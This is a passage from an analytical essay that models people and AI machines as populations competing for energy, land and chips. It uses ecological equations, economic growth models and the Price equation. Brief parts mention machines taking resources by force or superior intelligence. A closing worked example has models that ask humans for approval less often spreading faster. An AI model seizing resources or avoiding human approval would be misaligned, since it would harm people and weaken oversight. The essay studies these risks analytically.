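We can derive the competition coefficients from MacArthur's model by assuming that the resource adjusts much faster than the populations that use it. Let the resource renew itself like a pasture, at rate g up to a maximum level C. A unit of people takes it up at rate u and a unit of machines at rate v:

dR/dt = gR(1 − R/C) − (uH + vA)R

The human population gains members in proportion to what it takes up, with a conversion factor w, and loses them at rate m:

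dH/dt = H(wuR − m)

If the resource adjusts almost at once, dR/dt is zero and R = C(1 − (uH + vA)/g). Putting this into the equation for people gives

dH/dt = H[wuC − m − (wuC/g)(uH + vA)]

This is the Lotka–Volterra equation in another form. In the last bracket, one unit of people slows human growth in proportion to u and one unit of machines in proportion to v, so the competition coefficient a is v/u. The same steps for machines give b = u/v. If a unit of machines takes up three times as much of the resource as a unit of people, a is 3 and b is one third.

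The product of a and b is then always 1. Both populations can persist only if a is less than K/L and b is less than L/K, which requires the product to be less than 1. Two populations that live on a single resource therefore cannot share it indefinitely, except in an exact tie. In the earlier example in which both persisted, the product was 0.3 × 0.5 = 0.15, which amounts to assuming that people and machines live largely on different resources.

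With several resources, Cui and colleagues show that the coefficients depend on how far the two populations' needs overlap. Resources that are valuable, plentiful or slow to renew count for more. Suppose a unit of people takes 1 part of electricity and 2 of land, a unit of machines takes 2 of electricity and 1 of land, and the two resources count equally. To calculate each effect, we multiply the amounts for each resource and add the products. The effect of machines on people is 1 × 2 + 2 × 1 = 4, and the effect of people on themselves is 1 × 1 + 2 × 2 = 5, so a is 4/5 = 0.8. If the machines stop using land but use as much electricity as before, the first sum falls to 2 and a falls to 0.4.

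*Direct competition results from strong competiton for limited resource* (2012) points out that this derivation fails if the populations use up a resource completely, because the formula for R then gives a negative number. In *Coupling-induced oscillations in two intrinsically quiescent populations*, Mustafin (2015) studied the opposite case, in which the resources change much more slowly than the consumers. His model has two consumers that each have their own resource and hinder each other directly. Either would settle at a steady level by itself, but together they rise and fall in turn. Machines might resemble Mustafin's fast consumers, since installing chips takes a company less time than building a power line.

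Electricity also comes from outside the system, whereas grass reproduces within it. Cui and colleagues find that when a resource comes from outside, the competition coefficients change with the sizes of the two populations. An estimate of the coefficient a made today, when data centres use a small share of the world's electricity, would be of little use for modelling a world in which they use half of it.

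MacArthur's model also leaves out the ways competitors help each other. *Stability and feasibility of Microbial Consumer-Resource Model* (2026) describes a later version for microbes, which often feed on each other's waste products. Similarly, people build machines, and machines do work for people. An estimate of competition that ignores this help is likely to exaggerate the harm.

### Two limiting resources

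The resources in MacArthur's model can replace one another, as two kinds of food can, but many of the things that people and machines need cannot. Electricity cannot make up for a lack of food, and a data centre cannot run without chips, however much power it has. When every resource is essential, growth depends on whichever is scarcest relative to need.

Two populations can then coexist under three conditions, which Cui and colleagues set out using graphs. Each population must be able to survive on less of one resource than the other can. The supplies of the two resources must be balanced enough that a different resource limits each population. And each population must use relatively more of the resource that limits its own growth, so that its growth slows before it crowds out its competitor. If the last condition fails, the population that establishes itself first may keep the other out.

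*Elevated carbon dioxide is predicted to promote coexistence among competing species* uses a simpler version for plants that need both light and nutrients. A plant that needs less of both outcompetes the other, but both can survive if each needs less of a different one. More generally, the number of species that can coexist in these models is at most the number of limiting resources.

We can apply this to people and machines, with electricity and chips as the two resources. In the first example, machines needed less electricity than people to keep their numbers steady (3.3 against 5), but they need far more chips. If a chip shortage stops the machines from multiplying before they have drawn electricity down to 5, people persist. This balance is stable because machines use up mainly chips and people use hardly any. New chip factories could upset it by letting machines multiply until electricity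 limited them too, and they would then exclude people as before. In this model, today's shortage of high-bandwidth memory protects households from competition over power.

### Gause's experiments

Gause wanted to know whether one species would drive out another once the two had taken all the food. He used two species of *Paramecium*, single-celled animals that live in water and eat bacteria. He kept them in small tubes of salt solution, and every day he replaced the liquid, added a fixed ration of bacteria, and removed a tenth of the animals to count them. This kept the food supply constant and stopped waste from building up. He compared the populations by volume, because *P. caudatum* is more than twice as big as *P. aurelia*.

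When Gause grew each species alone on the smaller of two rations, *P. aurelia* reached 105 units of volume and *P. caudatum* reached 64. On twice the ration they reached 195 and 137, so food limited them. When he put the two together, both grew for about five days, by which time they were eating all the food he gave them. *P. aurelia* then kept growing, while *P. caudatum* dwindled and died out.

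We can use Gause's measurements to check the rule about R*. Judging by how much each species grew on the same ration, a unit of *P. caudatum* ate 1.64 times as much as a unit of *P. aurelia*. If we use this ratio and its inverse as the competition coefficients, their product is 1 and the Lotka–Volterra equations give an exact tie, so any mixture that ate all the food could persist. Gause broke the tie by removing a tenth of the animals each day. His growth rates were 1.12 a day for *P. aurelia* and 0.79 for *P. caudatum*. If we treat the removal as a steady loss of 0.1 a day, *P. aurelia* could replace its losses when 0.1/1.12, or 9 per cent, of the room was free, while *P. caudatum* needed 13 per cent. *P. aurelia* could therefore persist on less food, and it won, as the rule predicts.

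*P. aurelia* also grew faster. Gause removed the same share of both species every day, and when losses are equal, the species that grows faster has a lower R*. Machines and people have unequal losses because a chip lasts a few years and a person lasts many decades, so the machines in the earlier example could grow faster and still lose.

Changing the conditions could change the winner. Gause, Nastukova and Alpatov (1934), in *The influence of biologically conditioned media*, found that *P. caudatum* has the advantage when the outcome depends on how fast each species uses up food, and *P. aurelia* has it when the outcome depends on resistance to waste products. The competition coefficients also changed with the conditions. In one of Gause's experiments, each *Stylonychia*, another single-celled animal, took the place of 5.5 *P. caudatum*, while each *P. caudatum* took the place of only 0.12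 *Stylonychia*. In a thicker broth with wild bacteria, *P. caudatum* strongly affected *Stylonychia*, which had almost no effect on *P. caudatum*.

The outcome could also depend on the competitor. In an experiment that Macmillan's *Competitive Exclusion or Coexistence?* illustrates, *P. caudatum* died out when grown with *P. aurelia* but survived with *P. bursaria*. *P. aurelia* and *P. caudatum* both ate mainly floating bacteria, while *P. bursaria* ate mainly yeast.

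Gause's work on yeast is the best evidence that competition coefficients can be measured independently instead of fitted to the outcome of the competition. His two species slowed each other's growth with the alcohol they produced. When they had oxygen, the coefficients Gause calculated from each species' alcohol production agreed with those he got from growing them together. Without oxygen the match was poorer, because other waste products also had an effect. Nobody can study humans and machines separately under controlled conditions in this way, so a and b remain guesses, and Gause's results suggest that they would change with conditions.

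### Human numbers do not follow resources

All these models assume that a population grows faster when it has more resources. For people this holds only near starvation. Birth rates have fallen in nearly every country that has become rich, even though people there have far more food and electricity than their great-grandparents had. In most of these countries, birth rates are now too low to replace the population.

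In the Lotka–Volterra equations, a human population without competitors grows until it reaches its carrying capacity, K. Real populations can stop growing and start to shrink long before food or power runs out, so K is a poor predictor of how many people there will be.

A shrinking human population alongside a growing number of machines would therefore be weak evidence of competition, just as the decline of the partridges was. If we fitted the Lotka–Volterra equations to the numbers of people and machines in a rich country over the coming decades, we might well get a large value for a, even if machines had no effect on births. In the United States, Japan and much of western Europe, fertility had already fallen below the replacement level by the late 1970s, long before anyone built an AI data centre. To show that machines caused a decline, a researcher would have to compare places that differ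 in their exposure to machines but are otherwise alike, as the studies of electricity prices tried to do.

We could try to repair the model by giving people a growth curve that rises with resources at first and then falls. Such a curve has two break-even points, a low one where people are too poor to survive and a high one where they are rich and have few children. Where the curve is falling, becoming poorer would speed up population growth, so in the model machines could help people by making them poorer. The curve does not predict births well either, since they usually fall during a recession. Population size is therefore the wrong measure of harm in a rich country, because competition with machines could do people a lot of damage through higher bills and rents and lower wages without changing how many of them there are.

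The models are more useful for the poorest people. People who cannot get enough food or warmth die sooner, so there is a resource level below which a human population cannot sustain itself. The models predict exclusion only if machines push people below that level and keep them there. The price rises measured so far are far too small to do that to most households.

### Investment decides how many machines there are

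The models also assume that machines produce more machines. At present people order machines from factories, so the number of machines depends on how much investors spend. Canuto and Mazza (2019), in *Introduction to population dynamics and resource exploitation*, use such an equation for mining equipment, in which a share of what miners produce goes into new equipment and a fixed share of the old equipment wears out every year. They fitted it to data from the California gold rush.

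If investors pay for a fixed number of new machines, I, each year, and a share m of the existing ones wears out, then

dA/dt = I − mA

and the number of machines settles at I/m. With four new units a year and a loss rate of 0.2 this gives 20 units, and with a loss rate of 0.3 it gives about 13. In this equation, machines persist for as long as somebody pays for them, however high their R*. If the money stops, half of them are gone in three to four years.

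The consumer–resource model becomes accurate again if the machines' earnings pay for new ones. Suppose each unit earns enough in a year to buy half of another unit. Then I = 0.5A, and machines multiply at a rate of 0.5 a year, as in the first example. The growth rate μ then depends on what customers will pay, what chips cost, and what share of the profit the owners reinvest. Taxes or a loss of confidence could lower it. Owners could also spend the profits on something else, which has no equivalent in bacterial growth and is another reason it matters who owns the machines.

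### Machines can enlarge the supply

Machines might help build power plants and design better solar panels, and their income could pay for both. This might protect people if the supply keeps growing, but a single increase does not change R*, so the machines multiply until they have used up the extra supply.

Microbiologists have studied a similar case, in which one strain of microbe produces a resource that its competitors can also use. *How public can public goods be?* finds that Tilman's rule still holds, so the strain that can survive on the lowest level of the resource drives out the others. The producer wins if it gains more from the share it keeps than it loses by making the resource. Data-centre owners who build their own gas plants and keep the power are in a similar position. By this reasoning, people may not be able to share a resource that machines produce.

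A supply that keeps growing is different. Suppose it grows by 10 per cent a year, and the machines have μ = 0.5, m = 0.2 and k = 5 as before. Once they make up most of the demand, their numbers settle into the same growth of 10 per cent a year. To grow that fast they need more of the resource than they need to hold steady:

0.5R/(5 + R) − 0.2 = 0.1, so R = 7.5

People need only 5, so they can grow as well. In this example, people avoid decline as long as the supply grows by at least 5 per cent a year. The mechanism is plausible because fast-growing machines leave some of the supply for their competitors while they keep growing. But no supply on Earth can grow by 5 per cent a year forever, and once its growth stops, the machines catch up.

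### Machines can move elsewhere

Ugo Bardi, who wrote *The Limits to AIs* with the AI model Claude, thinks that machines will eventually leave most of the Earth to people. He compares people to grass and machines to trees. Trees usually win the competition for light by shading out the grass, but above a certain altitude it is too cold for trees, and grass grows there without competition from them.

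Bardi expects a similar boundary between machines and people. Solar panels work best in deserts, where few people have ever lived. They work badly in wet tropical forests, where clouds cut their output by 40 to 60 per cent, and at latitudes above about 60 degrees. He estimates that 30 to 40 per cent of the world's ice-free land is bad for panels but decent for people. Above all, he expects machines to move into space. A panel in orbit can receive 1,360 watts of sunlight per square metre around the clock, compared with an average of about 200 at the best sites on the ground. Bardi admits that computers in orbit would have trouble getting rid of heat and withstanding radiation, but he considers both problems solvable.

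In ecological terms, this is coexistence by using different resources. Machines would plausibly go to the sunniest places first, but it is much less clear that they would stop there. Trees cannot grow above the treeline, whereas a solar panel in Scotland still produces electricity, though less of it. A population that can sustain itself in two places will normally occupy both, even if one is much better. If machines in space had abundant resources, they could also maintain panels on farmland that produced less than the panels took to run.

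Bardi argues that minerals would run out before land. Panels and chips need silicon, copper, gallium and other materials, and machines with a limited stock of these would put their panels where the sun is strongest. In the two-resource model, minerals would then limit machines and land would limit people, which is one of the conditions for both to persist. But Bardi thinks the Moon, Mars and the asteroids may hold vast amounts of minerals. If machines could mine them cheaply, the shortage that he expects to protect farmland would end.

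People would also be worse off in Bardi's peaceful outcome, which he counts as a success. He expects machines to mine Earth's remaining minerals, while people fall back to a lower level of technology and a smaller population, living partly off the recycled ruins of the present civilisation. This resembles the case in which the Lotka–Volterra equations gave 4.7 billion people instead of 10 billion.

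## Adding prices, wages and ownership

In the ecological models, the population that can live on less of a resource takes it from its competitor and gives nothing in return. In a market, the highest bidder gets the resource and pays its owner. A person with a good wage can buy electricity even if a data centre would use it more efficiently, and a person who owns land gets richer when machines need more land.

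Suppose a person needs 1 unit of energy a year to live, counting food and heat. Machines earn 5 from each unit they use, and there are enough of them to buy any energy on sale, so the price is 5. Someone with a wage of 2 can buy only 0.4 units. If that person also owns x units, their income is 2 + 5x, and it has to cover a cost of 5:

2 + 5x ≥ 5, so x ≥ 0.6

Someone with no wage has to own the whole unit of energy they need to live. Owning energy protects people from price rises better than owning money. A pension of 3 a year fills the gap at today's price but not if the price doubles, whereas a person who owns 1 unit can live at any price.

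### Wages that rise and then fall

Moravec expected machines to put necessities out of reach by raising their price. Most economic models concentrate on the wage instead. The economist Robin Hanson, in *Economic Growth Given Machine Intelligence* (2001), started from a standard growth model in which output depends on technology, labour, ordinary computers and other capital. He then let some computers do a worker's whole job, so that they count as extra labour:

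Y = Z(H + U)^α K^β M^γ

Here Y is output, Z is technology, H is human labour, U is the labour of intelligent machines, K is other capital and M is ordinary computers. The exponents set how much each input contributes. They add up to less than 1, so doubling every input less than doubles output.

Investors buy an intelligent machine only if it costs less per year than a worker. The yearly cost is the price of the machine multiplied by the sum of the interest rate and the rate at which computer prices are falling. For example, if the machine costs $100,000, interest is 5 per cent and computer prices halve every two years, which is a fall of about 35 per cent a year continuously compounded, then the cost is

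100,000 × (0.05 + 0.35) = $40,000 a year

While workers earn less than the machine's yearly cost, nobody buys it, and cheaper ordinary computers raise wages by making workers more productive. Once the machine is worth buying, investors add more until the wage equals that cost. From then on the wage falls with computer prices, so in two years it would be $20,000. Hanson warns that the wage could fall below what a person needs to live if machines need less.

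Total income rises while wages fall. With values that Hanson calls conservative, the economy grows by 4.3 per cent a year without intelligent machines and by 45 per cent a year with them. After ten years with the machines, the wage would be about 3 per cent of its starting level, while output would be about 90 times as large. People who kept a constant fraction of all capital would therefore become much richer, even though their work would earn very little.

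The speed of this change depends on two assumptions that are hard to accept today. One is that computer prices keep halving every two years. The other is that investors can add machines instantly, although in Texas there is a queue for grid connections. The direction of the change depends less on these assumptions. Hanson found that wages can keep rising if rich people insist on some services from real humans, or if people's advantage in the hardest jobs has no limit.

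### Who owns the land

Hanson's model has no explicit limit on land or energy. Thomas Malthus argued in 1798 that when land is limited, a population grows until its members have barely enough to live on. Korinek and Stiglitz's *Artificial Intelligence and Its Implications for Income Distribution and Unemployment* (2017) considers whether AI could bring back this "Malthusian destiny". *The Rise of Artificially Intelligent Agents*, from the Darden School of Business, describes two versions of their scenario. In one, the richest people enhance themselves until they are in effect another species. In the other, superintelligent machines separate themselves from humanity. In both, the more productive group commands a growing share of scarce resources, and most people fall below subsistence.

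The reasoning is that companies can build more machines but not more land. As machine labour multiplies, each hour of work has less land to go with it, so wages fall and rents rise. A government could tax the rents and give the money to people who lose wages. The tax does little harm to production because it doesn't change the amount of land. Korinek and Stiglitz conclude that under plausible conditions, such taxes could compensate the losers.

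In a talk the next year, *Humans, Artificially Intelligent Agents, and the Return of Malthus*, Korinek (2018) treated people and machines as two populations of the same kind. Both consume goods, supply labor, and grow in number when each member gets more than it needs for upkeep, such as bread for a worker or electricity for a server.

A simple version of his model with invented numbers shows the effect of ownership. Output is the square root of the product of land and work, so in a competitive market landowners and workers each receive half. There are 10 units of land. A machine does as much work as four people, and people and machines each need 1 unit of output for upkeep. The numbers of people and machines settle as follows.

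| Who owns the land | People (billions) | Machines (billions) | Share of a person's upkeep that a wage covers |
|---|---|---|---|
| People, with no machines | 10 | 0 | 50 per cent |
| People, who use machines as long as each earns its upkeep | 13.3 | 6.7 | 25 per cent |
| People and machines, half each | 9.3 | 21.8 | 16 per cent |
| Machines | 0 | 40 | 12.5 per cent |

The last three rows use the same technology and differ only in who owns the land. When people own it all, machines increase the number of people the land can support, although wages fall by half. When machines own it all, a person can earn only an eighth of their upkeep, so no people survive. When each side owns half, both persist on the same land indefinitely, whereas in MacArthur's model two populations cannot share a single resource. Income from the land sustains its owners even if others would use it better.

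"Machines" in this table need not be legal owners. The effect is the same if a company or a human billionaire spends all their rents on more machines. The outcome depends on whether the rents pay for the upkeep of people or of machines. The last row shows that an economy can run without human customers, since the machines use up everything they produce. Korinek makes this point against the common idea that producers will always need people to buy their goods.

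Korinek finds that, in general, if machines keep getting more productive, human wages and population fall towards zero unless one of three conditions holds. The first is that people keep all the rents, leaving machines only their upkeep. The second is that machines have no use for the land and other fixed resources needed to produce people's goods. The third is that machines need something that cannot be produced without human work, as Butler guessed.

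The condition about rents looks stricter than it needs to be. If each machine did the work of ten people instead of four and people still owned half the land, the human population in the example would be 20 billion, because rents would have grown. In this example people die out only if their share of the land keeps shrinking. Population does not follow income in rich countries, so the table is more safely read as showing how many people the economy could support.

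### When machines can do every task

Korinek and Stiglitz assume that machines replace workers, whereas later models follow the replacement task by task. In *Scenarios for the Transition to AGI*, Korinek and Suh (2024) divide all work into small tasks that differ in how much computing they take. They define artificial general intelligence (AGI) as AI that can do every task people can. In their model, machines can do every task below a certain level of difficulty, and that level rises each year. The tasks depend on each other, so doing more of one helps little if the others lag behind.

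Wages stay high while there are too few workers for the tasks that only people can do. As automation proceeds, displaced workers move into the remaining tasks, until an extra worker adds no more to output than an extra unit of capital. This happens when the automated share of tasks reaches K/(K + L), where K is capital and L is labour, measured in units that do the same amount of work. Korinek and Suh start their simulations with 4.6 units of capital for each unit of labour, which puts the threshold at 4.6/5.6, or 82 per cent. If capital did not grow, wages would reach their lowest level while almost a fifth of tasks still could not be automated. Capital growth raises the threshold, so wages depend on how fast automation proceeds relative to investment.

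Korinek and Suh simulated four versions of this race.

- If machines take over a constant fraction of the remaining tasks each year and never finish, output grows by about 2 per cent a year and wages rise with it.
- If machines can do everything within 20 years, wages grow slightly at first and then collapse before automation is complete, while growth reaches 18 per cent a year.
- If full automation takes five years, the collapse comes after about three.
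- If a burst of automation leaves many hard tasks to people, wages collapse and then start to recover around the ninth year, once enough capital has built up to make labour scarce again.

In their units, the wage starts at about 1.4 and falls to 0.5 after full automation, a loss of nearly two-thirds.

Adding a resource in fixed supply, such as land or minerals, worsens the outlook for wages. In one of Korinek and Suh's scenarios, wages rise forever without such a resource. When the resource earns a tenth of total income, wages instead peak after about 10 years, and labour is no longer scarce after 25 years. The fixed resource makes each further investment less productive, so investors stop adding capital and automation outpaces capital accumulation, even though there are always some tasks that machines cannot do.

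*We Won't be Missed* (Restrepo, 2025) models what a wage would then be worth. Restrepo assumes that computing can eventually do any work and that the amount of computing grows without limit. He distinguishes bottleneck work, such as producing energy or food, which must expand for the economy to keep growing, from supplementary work, such as live performance, which need not. In his model, machines eventually take on every kind of bottleneck work, though people may still do some of it alongside them, and some supplementary work may be left entirely to people.

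A worker then earns at most the value of the computing that could do the same work, because anyone who charges more loses the job to a machine. If the work takes 2 units of computing and each unit earns 10, the wage is at most 20. Since the number of workers is roughly fixed while computing grows, labour's share of total income goes to zero.

Restrepo nevertheless proves that workers as a group earn at least as much as they did before computing existed. If they earned less, a group of them could leave, set up an economy without AI and produce what they produced before, and total output would rise. That cannot happen in a market that already uses everyone efficiently.

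This is compatible with the collapse in Korinek and Suh's simulations because the two results have different baselines. In Korinek and Suh's equations, the wage is 0.5 both after full automation and in an economy with no machines. Workers would lose what machines have added to their wages so far, which is most of a modern wage.

Restrepo points out that his proof fails if the economy needs another scarce resource. Workers who set up an economy without AI would still have to bid against data centres for land and energy. He replies that AI would also expand the supply of land and energy, and that even if it didn't, wages and rents together would still rise, because "we own these other factors just as we own labor". But many people own no land or power plants, whereas each worker owns their own labour. A family that rents its home could lose even if total wages and rents rise.

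The models therefore predict different falls in wages mainly because they make different assumptions about scarcity. In Restrepo's model, each extra unit of computing eventually adds as much to output as the one before, so the value of computing and the wage both stop falling. Hanson assumes that returns diminish, so the value of computing falls with the cost of making it. Limits on land and energy are a good reason to expect diminishing returns, so Hanson's result looks more likely if those limits are tight. Restrepo's looks more likely if solar panels on roofs and in deserts can meet the demand for energy.

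### Comparative advantage and its exception

*Human-AI Mutualism Is Unstable Under Capability Asymmetry* (Mohseni, 2026) summarises a well-known argument by the economics writer Noah Smith that people could keep good jobs even if AI were better at everything. Smith assumes that the total amount of AI is limited, so using it for one job means not using it for another. His argument applies the principle of comparative advantage, which the British economist David Ricardo used two centuries ago to explain why a country can gain from trading with another that is worse at making everything.

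Suppose a computer earns $1,000 an hour designing drugs, and could do an hour of a bookkeeper's work in six minutes. Using it for that work would cost $100 in lost earnings from drug design. An employer will therefore pay a human bookkeeper up to $100 for the hour, although the computer is ten times as fast. If drug design becomes more valuable, the bookkeeper's maximum pay rises with it. Actual pay may be lower if there are many bookkeepers.

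Smith grants an exception, which is that if energy can be turned into computing, it could pay to starve people in order to make more AI. The first example in this section helps to explain it. Let p be the price of energy, c the energy a machine would use to do someone's work, and e the energy the person needs to live. If energy is the machine's only cost, the wage can be no higher than pc, and staying alive costs pe. A person can live on wages alone only if

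pc ≥ pe, so c ≥ e

Whether a person can live on their wage depends on whether a machine would use more energy doing the work than the person uses living, whatever the price of energy. In the example, the machine needs 0.4 units of energy, so at a price of 5 the wage is 2. That wage buys 0.4 units, but the person needs 1, so they have to own the other 0.6. This shortfall stays the same when energy becomes more expensive, because the wage rises with the price. A machine also needs chips and a building, and these costs raise the highest wage that a person can charge.

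Land allows a rough test of which side of the line people are on. The cropland that feeds one person could power about 15 accelerators and their cooling. Restrepo cites estimates that a human brain performs between 10^16 and 10^18 operations a second. If we assume a round figure of 10^15 for an accelerator, matching a brain takes between 10 and 1,000 of them. People work about 40 of the 168 hours in a week, so replacing one worker takes an average of 2.4 to 240 accelerators running around the clock. Fifteen is within that range, so we cannot tell from these estimates whether people could outbid machines for cropland. Better chips will lower both ends of the range, though, and a machine may be able to keep accounts with much less computing than a whole brain does.

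Restrepo also argues that comparative advantage will not keep machines out of essential work. If people and machines divided the essential tasks, the part done by people would stay roughly fixed while the part done by machines grew. This imbalance would slow the economy until machines took over the human part as well. In Ricardo's two-country example, only one country has to specialise. A country large enough to make both goods does so and sets the relative price, and AI is in that position in Restrepo's model.

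Benzell and Fradkin, in the podcast episode *Will Super-Intelligence's Opportunity Costs Save Human Labor?*, suggest that his paper could be seen as a formal version of the argument that AI would still gain by trading with people. The paper supports that reading in that people keep some paid work, but it also limits how much they can earn. Comparative advantage guarantees a gain from trade, but the gain may be too small to live on, as the history of horses suggests.

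Those who share Smith's optimism have two good replies. The first, which Mohseni attributes to OpenAI head Sam Altman, is that people's care for other people gives them a lasting advantage. This is a version of Hanson's services from real humans, and it works if people with money to spend keep wanting those services. The second is that governments can prevent the exception by limiting how much energy goes to computing, as Texas has for now with its pause on grid connections.

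### When wealth multiplies

In Korinek's model, people who keep their share of the land survive. To study what could shrink that share, we can treat wealth as a population whose fitness is its growth rate. Machine-side wealth is wealth whose returns pay for more machines, whoever legally owns it, and human wealth is the rest.

Suppose people start with 90 per cent of all wealth, human wealth grows by 3 per cent a year and machine-side wealth by 10 per cent, continuously compounded. The ratio of human to machine-side wealth starts at 9 and shrinks by 7 per cent a year. It reaches 1 when

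9e^(−0.07t) = 1, so t = ln 9 / 0.07 ≈ 31 years

By then, human wealth is about 2.6 times what it was. People have lost almost half of their share and are much richer.

Wealth can grow at different rates even if both sides invest equally well. If everyone earns a 10 per cent return, the wealth of machine-side owners who reinvest all of it grows by 10 per cent, while the wealth of people who spend 70 per cent of that return on living expenses grows by 3 per cent. Korinek (2018), in *Artificially Intelligent Agents in Our Economy*, lists greater patience and greater productivity among the ways machines could gain resources while following market rules.

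A falling share becomes an absolute loss when people can afford less of something they need. Suppose the supply of energy is fixed and its price rises in step with total wealth. The share of the energy people can buy is then at most their share of the wealth. If they need a tenth of the supply to live, they reach that limit after about 63 years. By then their wealth has grown more than sixfold, but energy costs 59 times as much. They can afford far more manufactured goods than before and only just enough energy.

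Growth in the energy supply delays or prevents the fall in the amount of energy that people can afford. That amount falls only when the growth rate of total wealth exceeds the sum of the growth rates of human wealth and the energy supply. If the supply grows by 5 per cent a year, total wealth has to grow by more than 8 per cent, which happens after about 44 years, once people hold less than 29 per cent of all wealth. If the supply grows by 7 per cent a year or more, the amount never falls, because total wealth in this example grows by less than 10 per cent.

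The rising price of energy also raises the wealth of people who own it, so the calculation applies to people whose wealth is in other things or who sold their land early because they needed the cash.

In *If You're So Smart, Why Aren't You Rich?* (2006), the economists Lawrence Blume and David Easley studied which investors survive in the long run when people can trade claims on every future event and total output stays within limits. In these markets, survival depends only on how patient investors are and how accurate their beliefs are, not on how much risk they like. In the simplest case, each investor's score is the logarithm of their discount factor (the weight they give to next year's consumption relative to this year's) minus a penalty for inaccurate beliefs. Any investor who scores lower than a rival ends up with almost nothing.

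Suppose people weigh next year at 0.96 and machine-side investors at 0.99, and both have accurate beliefs. The scores differ by ln 0.99 − ln 0.96, or about 0.031. If their satisfaction rises with the logarithm of consumption, people's consumption relative to that of the machine side halves about every 22 years. Better forecasting could make up for impatience. If the machine side always gives a 50 per cent chance to an event that actually happens 60 per cent of the time, its penalty is

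0.6 × ln(0.6/0.5) + 0.4 × ln(0.4/0.5) ≈ 0.020

The machine side would still win. People could survive only by forecasting considerably better than this, and they seem unlikely to out-forecast advanced AI systems.

The theorem is less threatening to people than it sounds. In a growing economy, people may end up with a tiny share and still consume more each year. Blume and Easley also showed that the result can fail when people cannot trade claims on everything, as in real markets. For example, most people cannot sell their future wages or state pension, so they cannot lose them through impatience. A public fund that reinvested most of its returns on everyone's behalf would raise the growth rate of human wealth.

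### What would keep property secure

A person who survives by owning 0.6 units of energy depends on others respecting that ownership. Korinek mentions that machines could take resources outside the market by using superior intelligence to extract them or by brute force.

Robin Hanson argued in 2009 that a law all parties accept matters most, and that people could then live on the returns from what they own, much as retired people do. Mohseni reports this view and a proposal by the legal scholar Peter Salib and the philosopher Simon Goldstein to give AI systems the right to make contracts and hold property. Salib and Goldstein argue that these rights would allow repeated trade that benefits both sides. A shared law would protect people best if machines also relied on it against one another, because machines that ignored human property rights would then weaken their own. Machines might still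 agree on an exception for human property. Salib and Goldstein exclude the most capable systems from their argument, which may not need anything from people.

By contrast, Korinek's condition that people keep all the rents rules out property rights for machines. Such rights would make trade more orderly but let machine-side wealth multiply, as in the 31-year example. Denying them keeps the rents with people only if someone can enforce the ban against systems that may be more capable than the enforcers. Even then, denying property to AI systems would not be enough, because companies can already own land and spend the income on machines.

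Governments enforce property rights, but their reasons for doing so could change. Mohseni cites an argument by Jan Kulveit and colleagues that states have served human interests partly because they needed human labour and thinking. If labour's share of income goes to zero, as in Restrepo's model, wage taxes disappear and governments come to depend on the owners of computing. Taxes on rents could replace the lost revenue, but the people who need the money would have less economic power to demand it. How much they could still obtain would depend on what each side could do if cooperation broke down, which bargaining theory studies.

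Korinek also suggests a "human reservation", meaning restricted property rights set aside for people. In the example, each person might get the right to use 0.6 units of energy a year, but could not sell it or use it as collateral. This would protect people from their own impatience and from rising energy prices, and unlike a cash payment it would not need adjusting as prices rose. It would not protect them from anyone powerful enough to ignore their rights.

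## Testing whether automated systems evolve by natural selection

Some writers expect competition to erode any respect machines have for people's rights, because machines that ignore human interests will multiply faster than machines that consider them. This is a claim about evolution, and it could be true even if the total number of machines never changed.

To evolve by natural selection under Lewontin's conditions, automated systems must vary in a trait, pass that trait on to their copies, and multiply at different rates because of it. Suppose a company runs copies of one model on old and new chips, and adds copies only on the new chips because they are cheaper to run. The copies vary and those on new chips multiply faster, but a copy doesn't inherit the chip it runs on, so the model doesn't change.

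None of the conditions involves genes, and Hendrycks uses web browsers to illustrate them. Microsoft's monopoly gave Internet Explorer a head start, because some websites required it and users could not remove it. It still lost its users once many websites stopped working properly in it, and Microsoft now offers a browser built on the same technology as its rival Chrome. Internet Explorer's early success came from Microsoft's market power rather than the browser's own traits, while its decline came from its own faults. AI models also spread because of both their owners' market power and their own traits, so a model's popularity is not by itself evidence of selection.

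### Copies, lineages, companies and states

Whether automated systems meet the conditions for natural selection depends on what counts as an individual. Copies of a single model mostly don't meet them. They all start from the same weights, the numbers that determine how the model responds, and Heylighen (2026) points out in *The Evolutionary Origin of Values* that these stay frozen after training. A conversation affects what one copy writes next, because the earlier text becomes part of its input, but a new copy starts without that text. The copies therefore behave differently but pass on almost none of those differences.

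Agents that edit their own programs are an exception. *Adapting the Process of Adaptation* (Lo and Zhao, 2026) describes the Darwin Gödel Machine, an experimental system in which AI agents modify their own code, test the results and keep the successful changes for later generations. The system meets all three conditions, within an experiment that people set up.

Model lineages pass the test most clearly. Models differ in ability, price and manner. Developers often make a new model by retraining an older one, and even a model trained from scratch inherits methods and data that worked before. Hendrycks counts this as inheritance because the test requires only some resemblance between one version and the next. Customers and developers then run more copies of some models than of others, partly because of how the models differ. The philosophers Maarten Boudry and Simon Friederich wrote a paper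 against Hendrycks, but Boudry accepts these points in *The Selfish Machine*, his summary of that paper.

Companies differ in how carefully they test a model before release, and they can keep these habits for years. But companies rarely reproduce. Although some staff leave to found rivals, companies mostly grow, shrink or imitate one another. Boudry notes that empires similarly conquer their neighbours without producing small new empires, and he counts them as a marginal case of natural selection. Managers can also change a company's habits quickly, for example in response to a rival's bankruptcy.

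States are an even weaker case. There are about 200 of them, few have disappeared by conquest since 1945, and they change mainly through elections, coups and imitation. Scientific American's scenario describes a single contest, in which a state that spends less on its people overtakes a more generous one. Natural selection requires many such contests, because when few states form or disappear, luck can easily outweigh any inherited advantage.

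### Separating selection from redesign

The American geneticist George Price found an equation in the 1970s that splits a change in a population's average into two parts. One comes from some types multiplying faster than others, and the other comes from descendants differing from their parents. Harris (2026), in *A mathematical theory of evolution for self-designing AIs*, derives a version that we can apply to models:

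change in average z = Cov(w, z)/W + average(w × d)/W

Here z is the trait, w is the factor by which a type multiplies, W is the average of w over all copies, and d is the difference between the descendants' trait and the parents'. The covariance Cov(w, z) is the average of w × z minus the product of the averages of w and z. It is positive when types with more of the trait multiply faster.

Suppose a company runs 1,000 copies of three models. The trait is how many steps out of 100 a model takes without asking a person for approval. Customers dislike interruptions, so the models that ask less often spread faster. The company worries about this, so it makes each model's successor ask more often.

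| | Model A | Model B | Model C |
|---|---|---|---|
| Copies this year | 400 | 400 | 200 |
| Steps taken without asking | 20 | 40 | 60 |
| Copies next year | 400 | 800 | 800 |
| Number by which it multiplies (w) | 1 | 2 | 4 |
| Steps its successor takes without asking | 15 | 30 | 45 |

The average copy takes 36 steps without asking this year, and W is 2. The average of w × z is 88, so

selection = (88 − 2 × 36)/2 = +8

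redesign = (0.4 × 1 × (−5) + 0.4 × 2 × (−10) + 0.2 × 4 × (−15))/2 = −11

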